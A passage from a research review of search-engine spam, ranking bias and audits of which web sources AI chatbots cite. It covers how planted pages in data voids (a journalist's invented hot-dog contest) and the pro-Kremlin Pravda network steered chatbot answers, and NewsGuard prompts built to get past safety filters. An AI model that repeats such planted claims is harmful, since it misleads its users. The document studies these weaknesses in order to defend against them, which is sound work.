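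The answer to the question in the paper's title is therefore mixed. Google's results had somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, but the pages returned by all the engines became more repetitive in vocabulary. Bevendorff and colleagues concluded that search engines and spammers were taking turns gaining the advantage. The researchers chose product reviews because commissions make them especially vulnerable to spam, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for subjects where clicks earn nothing.

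Some of the spam sites, including socialmoms.com and distrotest.net, probably used domains that their original owners had sold or lost. Spammers were still exploiting lapsed domains after the directories were gone. Magazines were the most common newcomers among the top sites, which suggests that a respected publication can make money by adding a section of low-quality reviews.

Google has a policy against parasite SEO, a related practice in which a marketer places content on a reputable site to benefit from its ranking. The European Commission opened an investigation into how Google enforces this policy. In *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam*, Google calls the investigation misguided and points out that a German court dismissed a similar claim. Demoting part of a publisher's site can cost the publisher money, so even an anti-spam policy can lead to accusations of bias.

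### Favouring the prominent

In 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum argued that directories and search engines were both biased toward prominent sites, even when everyone followed the rules. A site has to get into an index and then rank high enough for people to see it.

Yahoo's directory gave an advantage to favoured marketers through a shortcut, and later to those who paid a fee. A search engine can favour the same kinds of sites without anyone deciding to. Its crawler follows links, so it is more likely to find pages that many others link to, and a link-based ranking then places those pages higher. The Wilson Quarterly's *Searching Web Equality*, a summary of the article, mentions an estimate of 800 million web pages at the time. Each leading search engine indexed only a small fraction of them, so most pages were missing from its rankings.

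Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that competition would solve this, and expected a market for search to cater to mass tastes. They wanted public oversight of search engines and disclosure of how each one indexed and ranked pages.

Search engines adopted neither proposal. *The Politics of Search* (Granka, 2010), written a decade later while Granka worked at both Google and Stanford, defended keeping ranking formulas secret. Granka argued that the general principles of ranking were already public and that publishing the exact weights would mostly help spammers. Also, if every engine copied the best formula, a site that ranked badly on one would rank badly on all of them. The history of link spam supports the argument about spammers. But secrecy means outsiders have to take an engine's fairness largely on trust, much as DMOZ's editors had to trust a private forum.

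Granka also argued that search engines differ from news editors because they apply general rules instead of deciding case by case. This makes personal favours less likely, but a general rule can still favour well-connected sites every time it is applied. Search engines also learn from what users click, which Granka compared to voting. The comparison is imperfect because users rarely look at most of the results. The web-tracking study *You are how (and where) you search?* (2023) found that the top five results received about 90% of clicks and that more than 97% of search visits never went past the first page.

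Directories could also be biased without favouritism. DMOZ had fifteen top-level headings for sites in English and one, called World, for every other language. Almost 75% of the listings were in English in 2003, though World had grown to about a third of the directory by May 2005. Volunteers can only describe sites they can read, so a directory's coverage depends on who offers to help.

### Does ranking by popularity keep new sites out?

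If people find pages through a search engine and then link to what they find, the top-ranked pages gain more links and become harder to displace. Cho and Roy (2004), in *Impact Of Search Engines On Page Popularity*, looked for this pattern by downloading 154 websites twice, seven months apart. The 20% of pages with the most incoming links gained about 70% of the new links, and the bottom 60% gained almost none.

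That alone doesn't incriminate search engines, because people who only follow links will also reach popular pages more often. Cho and Roy couldn't observe the same web without search engines, so they compared two mathematical models. In the first, people only follow links, and a page's visits are proportional to its popularity, P. In the second, people only use a search engine that ranks pages by popularity. They took two relationships from real data:

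visits ∝ R^(−3/2)

R ∝ P^(−3/2)

R is the page's position in the results, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first line describes how quickly clicks decrease down the list, and the second describes how position depends on popularity. Together they make visits proportional to P^(9/4). Suppose 90% of users like one page and 10% like another. The more popular page gets 9 times as many visits if people follow links, but 140 times as many if they search.

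Cho and Roy then introduced a new page that everyone would like but that only one user in 100 million knew at first. It took about 25 units of time to become popular when people followed links, and 1,650 when they searched, 66 times as long. Once the page began to rise in the search model, it became popular almost immediately. A search engine could therefore shorten the wait by briefly promoting good new pages, if it could recognise them.

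Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006), in *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, tested the idea on 28,164 websites. They got the number of links to each site from Yahoo and its traffic from Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar. If people only followed links, a site with ten times as many links should get about ten times the traffic. Under the search model, it should get between 63 and 178 times as much. Over much of the range, it actually got only about six times as much.

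The two teams made different assumptions about what people search for. Cho and Roy assumed that the engine always returns the same pages in the same order, as if everyone typed the same query. They acknowledged that this was unrealistic for search in general, and suggested treating their model as the results for one query, such as "XML". Fortunato and colleagues allowed for different queries, many of which match only a few pages. A page about a village's bell foundry might rank below millions of others on the whole web, but it can still come first in a search for the foundry if only eight pages mention it.

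To check this explanation, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues counted the pages that matched each of 200,000 real queries from the search engine AltaVista. They then simulated 4.5 million searches with the same mix of broad and narrow queries, and the simulated traffic closely followed the real pattern. *The egalitarian effect of search engines* (2006), the conference version of the paper, gives these details and claims that search makes traffic more equal than following links would. The journal version more cautiously describes search engines as "mitigating" the advantage of popular sites.

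The traffic data are strong evidence against the extreme concentration that the simple search model predicts. They don't establish how long a good new page has to wait, because they compare sites at one time instead of following newcomers. They also include visits that didn't come from a search engine. Fortunato and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that people may see less need to link to sites that a search engine already makes easy to find.

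Both teams could be right about different searches. When many people type the same broad query, they see much the same list, so Cho and Roy's assumption is reasonable. Popular sites probably have their greatest advantage for these queries. A new site has a better chance with a specific question that few other pages answer.

### Corruption and repair compared

A dishonest editor and a successful spammer cause different amounts of damage, and different people are able to notice and stop them.

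| | Hand-made directory | Link-based ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can corrupt it** | An editor within their own categories, senior editors or staff across the whole directory, and anyone who buys a listed address | Anyone who can publish pages, buy links or post them on other people's sites, and staff who can change the ranking rules |
| **How many pages one corruption affects** | Usually one listing or category, but other sites and search engines may copy or count the listing | One trick can lift thousands of pages until the engine responds, and one bad rule can affect every query |
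| **Who can detect it** | Readers can see a bad listing and rivals can notice a missing one, but only insiders can see why an editor made the decision | Readers can see poor results, but the engine holds the ranking data, and outsiders need large samples to find a pattern |
| **How to repair it** | Remove the listing or the editor, then check the affected categories by hand | Change the formula or penalise the site, which works quickly at scale but can hurt honest sites and lasts only until spammers adapt |

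## What do AI systems cite from the open web, and how easily is it steered?

AI systems that search the web choose their sources from the same pages as search engines, which have fought spam for decades. To study those choices, researchers ask a system a set of questions, record the links in its answers and check each website against credibility ratings or a popularity ranking. Each audit describes particular products at a particular time, and companies have since replaced most of the models audited in 2025.

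### Four assistants and 100 false claims

*Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) audited ChatGPT with GPT-4o and with GPT-5, the AI search service Perplexity, and Alibaba's Qwen Chat in the second half of 2025. It used 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, US politics and local matters, reworded so that a search would be less likely to lead straight back to the fact-checker's article.

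Each assistant received every claim in six versions, three from a user who wanted to check the claim and three from a user who believed it and wanted confirmation. Each assistant had 600 conversations in total, all through its ordinary website with search switched on. The researchers then looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 domains, and added some rules of their own, such as counting government sites as credible and social media as mixed.

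| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible sources | 75.2% | 71.4% | 86.3% | 80.0% |
| Non-credible sources | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Conversations citing disinformation | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Average sources per conversation | 14 | 20 | 6 | 8 |

Non-credible sources were rare, but about one ChatGPT conversation in seven still cited a disinformation site. One reason is that GPT-5 cited more than three times as many sources per conversation as Perplexity, so it had more chances to include a bad one. Its sources were also about three times as likely as Perplexity's to be non-credible.

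The war in Ukraine was one of the worst topics. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on it, and roughly three-quarters of them had ties to Russian propaganda outlets. The user's attitude mattered less. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for the doubtful user and 2.7% for the believer, a difference within the margins of error.

GPT-5 could automatically switch into a "thinking" mode, in which it reasoned for longer before answering, and did so in 58 of its 600 conversations. In those conversations, 85.8% of the sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, compared with 69.8% and 2.2% in the rest. The credible share was higher in all five topics, so the mix of topics can't explain the whole gap. But GPT-5 may have switched modes more often for claims that had better sources available. Settling the question would require testing the same claims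 with the mode on and off.

Vykopal and colleagues left unrated websites out of the credibility figures. This avoids guessing, but the figures then describe only sites that somebody has already assessed. If an assistant cites a page that someone put up last week to promote a falsehood, the assistant's score will usually stay the same. Qwen Chat, which had the second-best credibility rate, also cited the largest share of unrated sites.

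The choice of claims probably also made the assistants look better than they would on new rumours, which fact-checkers have not yet covered. Fact-checkers had already written about all the claims tested, and about 89% of the ChatGPT conversations cited at least one fact-checking site. An assistant that rarely cites non-credible sources can still rely on them heavily in a single answer. When Qwen Chat cited a non-credible source, about 60% of the factual statements in that answer rested on such sources.

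### How closely do the citations match Google's results?

AI systems often cite sites that Google doesn't show on its first page for the same question, but estimates of how often vary widely. Most measurements concern AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its ordinary results.

*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp et al., 2025) compared Google with five AI search products in September 2025. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith et al., 2026) ran 11,500 queries through Google and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 7 and 8 December 2025. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected trending searches from 13 March to 21 April 2026. Two other audits covered narrower sets of questions. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) asked for rankings of consumer products and services, and *Answer Bubbles* (Huang,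 Goyal et al., 2026) used factual questions that people had typed into Google.

| Audit | Questions | AI system | What the figure counts | Match with Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 55,393 trending searches | AI Overviews | Cited domains that are also on Google's first page | 70% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | 4,706 mixed queries | AI Overviews | Cited domains that are also in Google's top ten | 47% |
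| Grossman and colleagues | 7,439 mixed queries for which all systems gave sources | AI Overviews | Pages in both lists, out of all pages in either | 18% |
| Grossman and colleagues | The same queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Pages in both lists, out of all pages in either | 16% |
| Chen and colleagues | 1,000 requests for rankings | Perplexity Sonar Pro | Domains in both lists, out of all domains in either | 15% |
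| Chen and colleagues | The same requests | GPT-4o | Domains in both lists, out of all domains in either | 4% |
| Huang and colleagues | 11,000 factual questions | AI Overviews | Overlap between the 100 domains each system cited most | 68% |
| Huang and colleagues | The same questions | GPT-4o mini with search | Overlap between the 100 domains each system cited most | 25% |

Much of the variation comes from how overlap is calculated. If Google and an AI system each list nine pages and share three, a third of the AI system's pages match. But the two lists contain 15 different pages in total, so Grossman and colleagues' method gives 3 out of 15, or 20%. Their 18% for AI Overviews therefore means roughly three in ten of the cited pages were also on Google's first page. Exact pages also match less often than domains, because two systems can cite different articles from the same newspaper.

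Huang and colleagues pooled the citations from all 11,000 queries before comparing them, so their 68% doesn't measure how often systems cite the same sites for the same question. Two systems can both rely heavily on Wikipedia, Reddit and Quora overall and still cite different sites for a given question.

Overlap also depends on the type of question. Grossman and colleagues found an overlap of 24% between AI Overviews and Google on debate questions, such as whether the law should protect LGBT rights, but only 8% on shopping keywords. Thousands of pages could answer a request for a good lamp, so two systems can choose different ones. This helps explain why Chen and colleagues, who asked only for rankings, found so little overlap.

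In a check on 100 queries, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with those of Bing, another conventional search engine, than with AI Overviews, so a low overlap with Google doesn't show that an AI system has chosen bad sources. Random variation can't explain the low figures. When Grossman and colleagues ran the same query twice, the two lists overlapped by 78% for Google's ordinary results, 66% for AI Overviews and 46% for Gemini.

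Over longer periods the citations change much more. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after two months and found that only 18% of the pages in AI Overviews were the same, compared with 45% in ordinary results. Depending on the system, between 9% and 27% of answers to yes-or-no questions also changed within five minutes, even at the least random setting available. For example, the AI Overview on whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre changed from "no" to "yes" in that time.

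### Are the sources better or worse than Google's?

Xu and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited more credible domains than the first page of results beside them. Grossman and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction when they asked what each member of the US Congress was known for. Sites with questionable ratings made up 11.4% of the sources in AI Overviews and 15.0% of Gemini's, compared with 10.6% in Google's ordinary results.

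Grossman and colleagues measured credibility using the broad categories of Media Bias/Fact Check, which had ratings for only about half of the sources. Xu and colleagues instead gave each domain a numerical score, because a careful newspaper and a partisan outlet can fall into the same category. They note that an earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which also used categories, had found AI Overviews to be less credible than ordinary results.

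The choice of questions may matter just as much. Google says it shows an overview when it has high confidence in the quality of the answer, and it showed one for only 13.7% of the trending searches, so Xu and colleagues may have seen mostly the easier cases. Google showed an overview 93.8% of the time for the questions about politicians. Neither audit suggests that AI Overviews rely on much worse sites than ordinary Google results do, and the evidence against Gemini is only a little stronger.

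Citing more credible sites wouldn't necessarily make the answers match their sources. Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of them. The credibility of the source made little difference to this rate.

### Popular sites and the long tail

The sites AI systems cite are somewhat less popular than those in Google's ordinary results, especially at the top of the list. In Grossman and colleagues' audit, the first source came from one of the web's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries in Google's ordinary results, 40.0% in AI Overviews and 32.6% in Gemini. When they counted every source, the gap between Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews shrank to 1.3 percentage points. Kirsten and colleagues, who also counted every source, found a similarly modest gap of 38% against 34%.

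Some systems cite very few pages written by ordinary users. In Huang and colleagues' audit, social media supplied 13.4% of the sources in Google's ordinary results and 8.5% in AI Overviews, but only 0.1% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drew 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference works. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern for consumer electronics, where social sites made up 34% of Google's sources and 1% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's. Some products behave almost as if someone had excluded forums by hand, but an outsider can't tell whether their makers set such a rule.

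In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The four products cited 7,675 domains. The top 25, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations, while 59.1% of domains appeared only once. An editor could check the top 25 fairly quickly, but could hardly check all 7,675.

Allaham and Diakopoulos also ran the text of 19,154 cited pages through Pangram, a program that estimates whether text is AI-generated. It classified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

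These figures are probably too low. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI-generated texts, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated material. The researchers assumed, but couldn't confirm, that AI had written all 105. An AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong. Pangram flagged some pages on PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers, and a chatbot may well have polished the English of a sound paper. Only 2.9% of the flagged pages came from the 25 most-cited domains, and the rest came from sites that an editor would be less likely to know.

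### The pages that AI systems can't use

Publishers have already removed part of the open web from some AI systems. A website's robots.txt file tells automated visitors what they may take. A publisher can block Google-Extended in that file to keep its pages out of the training of future Gemini models and out of Gemini's cited answers, while staying in Google Search.

Grossman and colleagues noticed the effect when they found that Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC, *The New York Times*, *Nature* and *Consumer Reports*, although each appeared for at least 20 queries in both Google's ordinary results and AI Overviews. All 21 blocked Google-Extended, as did Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Yelp and Tripadvisor, which Gemini also never cited.

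Publishers have a commercial reason to block AI crawlers. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, and publishers that depend on advertising lose money when readers stop visiting. But blocking can leave an AI system with worse sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos point to research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. Some of Gemini's weaker sources on politicians may therefore reflect what it was allowed to use, as well as how it ranked pages.

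Sites that block also had fewer citations in AI Overviews, even after Grossman and colleagues controlled for popularity and subject. This is puzzling because Google says the block doesn't affect AI Overviews, and that publishers can leave them only by leaving its search results. The cause may be something else these sites share, such as paywalls.

A publisher can also sell an AI company a licence to use its articles. The licence can give that company access to pages its competitors can't use, so what a chatbot can cite depends partly on its maker's contracts. Outsiders can measure blocking because robots.txt files are public, but licence terms are usually private. Access seems to differ between companies. GPT-4o mini cited Reuters for 5% of Huang and colleagues' questions, while Gemini never cited it in Grossman and colleagues' audit. The teams asked different questions and neither looked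 at licences, so these results can't show that a contract caused the difference.

An allowlist is subject to the same restrictions, even if its sources are excellent. In December 2025, Gemini would not have cited Reuters, the BBC or *Nature* even if all three had been on the list.

### An invented hot-dog contest

Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, was the journalist in Einarsson and colleagues' example whose invented claim AI assistants repeated within a day. As he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, in 2026 he wrote a page ranking technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, invented a contest in South Dakota and put himself first. ChatGPT and Google's AI both repeated the ranking. He also made up a list of traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the interviewer searched for it during their conversation,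 an AI Overview described one of the invented officers.

Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that Germain's topic was easy to dominate because hardly anyone had ever searched for it. The topic was a data void, a query on which little reliable material exists. There was no honest page to outrank his, and fact-checkers had no reason to write one.

A rival's failure supports this explanation. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* published a page that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the AI system she was trying to fool still named Germain. By then his own page, his BBC article and several blog posts had filled the void with mentions of his title. He thinks they gave him the advantage, even though the BBC article explained that the contest was a hoax.

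Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, tested 56 topics with one planted page each. The page surfaced in 31% of the conditions they tried on ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Only about a quarter of the answers that used it carried a warning.

Germain also found more serious, commercial examples. AI answers about a medical product drew on a fake study a company had put online, and financial advice came from sponsored articles. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. Companies have many opportunities to influence answers to product questions, because AI systems readily cite sellers. When Chen and colleagues entered queries from people ready to buy, between 52% and 68% of the citations went to companies' own websites.

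### The Pravda network

Germain needed one page, whereas the Pravda network, a group of some 150 pro-Kremlin websites, published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argued in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that the network's real audience was AI systems rather than human readers.

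NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories that a Russian fake news network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehood in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, they debunked it in 48% and gave no clear verdict in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that this showed a successful campaign to poison AI systems. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all of its prompts or its scoring rules, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends its leading and malicious prompts on the grounds that some real users want to confirm a false belief or get help spreading one. That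 is a fair reason to include such prompts, but including them makes the 33% a poor guide to what a typical user would see.

Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They wrote 13 prompts and gave each one four times to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 in both Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claim. A Pravda site appeared in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used it to support the false claim. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves.

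The most telling result was which prompts led to Pravda sites. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, five closely followed very specific Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Armenia, and three concerned broad claims that major news organisations had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts produced 14 of the references and the specific stories produced 20. If the references had been spread evenly, the three broad prompts would have produced about eight. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that chatbots cited the network where it had little competition, not because it had flooded the web.

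This is good evidence that scarcity matters, although 13 prompts on one day are a small sample. It doesn't rule out that the network is trying to influence AI. Someone who publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that nobody else does, and may choose them for that reason. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately. The disagreement is mainly about how worried to be. If volume were enough, the network could influence answers about any major event, but if it also needs a void, most users will rarely see its claims.

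*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study of how chatbots surface Russian state media, also connects propaganda with voids. According to Odessa Journal, the researchers asked 300 questions in five languages, and about 18% of the answers cited Russian state or pro-Kremlin media. The share was about 25% for manipulative questions and just over 10% for neutral ones. Such citations were more likely where reliable information was lacking. The 18% is higher than Alyukov and colleagues' 8% partly because it covers state media in general, not just one network.

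Web access can make a chatbot both more useful and easier to mislead. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that the rate of false claims in NewsGuard's tests had doubled in a year, during which chatbots gained web access and became less likely to decline questions. Because both changes happened in the same year, the figures can't show which did more harm. By January 2026, 11 chatbots were repeating false claims in more than 28% of tests, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

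A more recent test was more encouraging. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. The experiment used two questions per story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six popular chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. This doesn't establish that chatbots improved after January, because the stories, products and scoring differed, and NPR used no malicious prompts.

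NPR also checked the first page of results from four search engines. A page failed only if every relevant result repeated the falsehood uncritically. Even by this lenient standard, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either, and Bing's failed to debunk the stories most of the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers included useful context and links. The chatbots mostly cited state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them, so the chatbots probably did better more because of how they handled sources than because of which ones they found. Claude was a partial exception, since such sites appeared more often in its failed answers.

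### What would an allowlist change?

An allowlist would have stopped all 150 Pravda sites and Germain's hot-dog page. Instead of just registering a domain and publishing a page, an attacker would have to get the material onto a site already on the list. The allowlist would also remove most of the long tail of sites that AI systems cite only once.

Excluded sources can still reach AI systems through pages written by users. The Decoder reported that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites directly in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. An allowlist can leave VK out, but Wikipedia is a harder case because it is both editable and widely useful. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had steadily used Pravda sites as sources. A system whose list included Wikipedia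 could therefore repeat a claim from a site that the same list excluded. Because Wikipedia's edits are public, this attack is easier to notice than a page on an obscure website, and other contributors can undo it, but an AI system may retrieve the article before they do.

Attackers can buy space on a listed site, a form of parasite SEO, because a list that approves whole domains lets in a newspaper's sponsored articles along with its reporting. Approving only certain sections would be safer, but someone would have to update the list as the publisher reorganised its pages.

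Spammers once bought lapsed domains for their DMOZ listings, and an allowlist would also make such domains attractive again. Each address on a shorter list is more useful to an attacker, because a planted page has fewer others to compete with. An allowlist therefore makes an attack harder but can make a successful one more effective. None of these audits tested the same attack with and without a list, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

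Data voids are harder to deal with because excluding bad pages doesn't supply the missing information. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he had seen conspiracy theories whose only debunking was in Turkish. A chatbot found it and explained it to him in English. An allowlist of well-known English-language outlets would have excluded it. The system would then have had to decline the question, as the Icelandic service does when its corpus has no answer, or rely on what it learned in training.

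More reliable coverage would help AI systems whether or not they use a curated source list. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are wrong more often where there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones, and that fact-checking articles can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Alyukov and colleagues recommend more support for journalism and academic research on neglected subjects, and want search engines to pass on warnings about data voids to the chatbots that use their results.

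## Does restricting retrieval to approved sources make answers more accurate?

In March 2025, neurologists in Düsseldorf measured the effect of an allowlist directly by asking three AI models the same questions with and without one. They reported in *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) that all three models were more accurate when restricted to two professional websites. But the researchers had written the questions from guidelines that appear on those websites.

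### Two websites and 130 questions

The questions came from an earlier study, *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025) chose 13 recent guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), on subjects such as epilepsy, headache and brain death. They picked five points from each guideline and wrote two questions about each point, one asking for a fact and one describing an invented patient.

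For the allowlist experiment, the team asked three models from the AI search company Perplexity the 130 questions. Sonar and Sonar-Pro both used Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could process more source text at once. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro used DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Each model answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only aan.com and neurology.org, the domains of the academy and its journals. OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only biomedical literature, answered the same questions for comparison.

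Two neurologists scored each answer as correct (2), inaccurate (1) or wrong (0) without knowing which system or setting had produced it, and a third settled disagreements. An inaccurate answer was incomplete or had a small error that could mislead. A wrong answer did not address the question, or was incorrect, badly incomplete or potentially harmful.

| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two domains only | Rise in average score (0 to 2) |
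|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% | 0.23 |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% | 0.08 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% | 0.08 |

OpenEvidence, a specialist medical service, got 82% right. The allowlist brought the cheapest Perplexity model close to that score and the other two slightly above it, though not by a statistically significant margin.

The allowlist had much less effect on the worst answers. Sonar was wrong 11.7% of the time on the open web, and the allowlist cut that by about a third. In the two stronger models, the share of wrong answers hardly changed, and the list mostly corrected answers that were already nearly right. Their average scores rose by 0.08, as expected if eight in every hundred answers went from inaccurate to correct, since each such change adds one point.

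The kind of source also mattered less as the models got stronger. Sonar's odds of a higher rating halved when it cited at least one blog, news site or general health portal, and doubled when it cited the AAN or its journals. Sonar-Pro's ratings rose significantly with AAN citations but did not fall significantly with weak sources. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, neither kind of source made a significant difference. These are correlations, and a model may cite a blog because the question is hard to match to a guideline. Still, they fit the idea that a stronger model can disregard a poor page that would mislead a weaker model.

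Restriction seems to have made the answers more consistent too. Open-web Sonar received different ratings across its four attempts on 32.5% of questions, compared with 13.3% for Sonar-Pro with the allowlist. (The paper calculates these percentages from 120 questions, not 130.) Masanneck and colleagues concluded that the allowlist halved the variability, but the two figures come from different models as well as different settings, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the allowlist.

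### The list that was known to hold the answers

The allowlist was an almost ideal match for the questions. Every question had its answer in an AAN guideline, and the academy publishes all its guidelines on one of the permitted domains and many of them on the other. Someone who picks sites before users ask their questions can't be sure the sites will contain the answers. The raters also marked the answers against those guidelines, so a model that searched the open web and followed a European guideline with different advice could lose marks even though its source was also a respectable authority.

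Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge the problem but give three reasons to think it didn't produce the whole gain. They had partly paraphrased the guidelines, no model got everything right, and OpenEvidence did about as well while drawing on a much broader literature. The first two reasons are weak, because paraphrasing makes a passage harder to find but doesn't remove it, and imperfect scores show only that the models made mistakes.

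The comparison with OpenEvidence arguably counts against broad professional collections. OpenEvidence scored 82%, which is closer to the two stronger Perplexity models' scores on the open web (80% and 81%) than to their scores with the allowlist. This isn't a clean test either, because OpenEvidence runs on an undisclosed model. But it gives no sign that a broad professional collection can improve accuracy as much as two well-chosen domains did.

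A later test on the same questions also suggests that restricting retrieval makes answers more accurate. *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology* (Kirschner, Epping and colleagues, 2026) reports a June 2025 test of Prof. Valmed, which searches a curated database of guidelines, regulators' documents and clinical studies. Prof. Valmed is the first chatbot of its kind to carry Europe's CE mark as a medical device. It was correct 76% of the time and wrong 7% of the time, and refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death. It did significantly better than Sonar on the open web, about as well as Sonar restricted to the two domains, and significantly worse than the best restricted model.

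Prof. Valmed's database is a more realistic example of curation, because its makers had to serve doctors in every specialty. As a European product, Prof. Valmed may have been at a disadvantage when tested on American guidelines, although it cited AAN guidelines more than half the time. It may also have had an advantage, because the questions and sample answers were already public and could have been in its training data.

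The neurology experiment is therefore good evidence of how much a system gains when somebody already knows which website holds the answer, but it provides little evidence about questions that nobody foresaw. Masanneck and colleagues suggest a fairer test: having a system answer the AAN questions using only European guidelines. They also propose having a program choose a new allowlist for each question, but the value of this approach would depend on how often the program picked the right authority.

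### General models against specialist medical tools

Medical AI companies limit their tools to professional literature. Comparing these tools with general models is a weak test of whether this restriction improves accuracy, because the products also differ in their underlying models, instructions and answer length. The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 also produced conflicting results.

General models beat specialist medical tools in the most disputed comparison. In June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a medical centre in New York, that compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on medical licensing questions and OpenEvidence 89.6%. On realistic health conversations, GPT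 scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

Both sets of questions were already public benchmarks, and a panel of AI models judged the answers. Peer reviewers objected that general models had trained on the benchmark answers, which could bias the judging in their favour. Oermann's team then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians, and had three physicians rate each answer without knowing its source. The general models also did better on these questions.

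Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that two outside experts found this last part the most convincing. One of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, also thought physicians' overall rankings would favour the more fluent and conversational models. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, which Oermann rejected. UpToDate complained that nobody could reproduce the results, and the team had indeed released only a sample of the 100 questions.

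Within weeks, another large study found the opposite. For *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) took 620 questions that physicians had typed into OpenEvidence in June 2026. They collected answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, with web search switched on for the general models. Then 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties without knowing which system had written them. OpenEvidence came first on all five criteria. The physicians judged its answers more accurate than GPT-5.5's in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the rest.

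OpenEvidence emailed the survey to 12,000 physicians, and just over 1% completed it. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer, and the physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. OpenEvidence's largest lead was for the quality of its sources, but in the main analysis the physicians saw the answers without citations, so they could judge only the sources mentioned in the text. But OpenEvidence also led among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, and on questions from HealthBench, a benchmark it did not help write, though by less.

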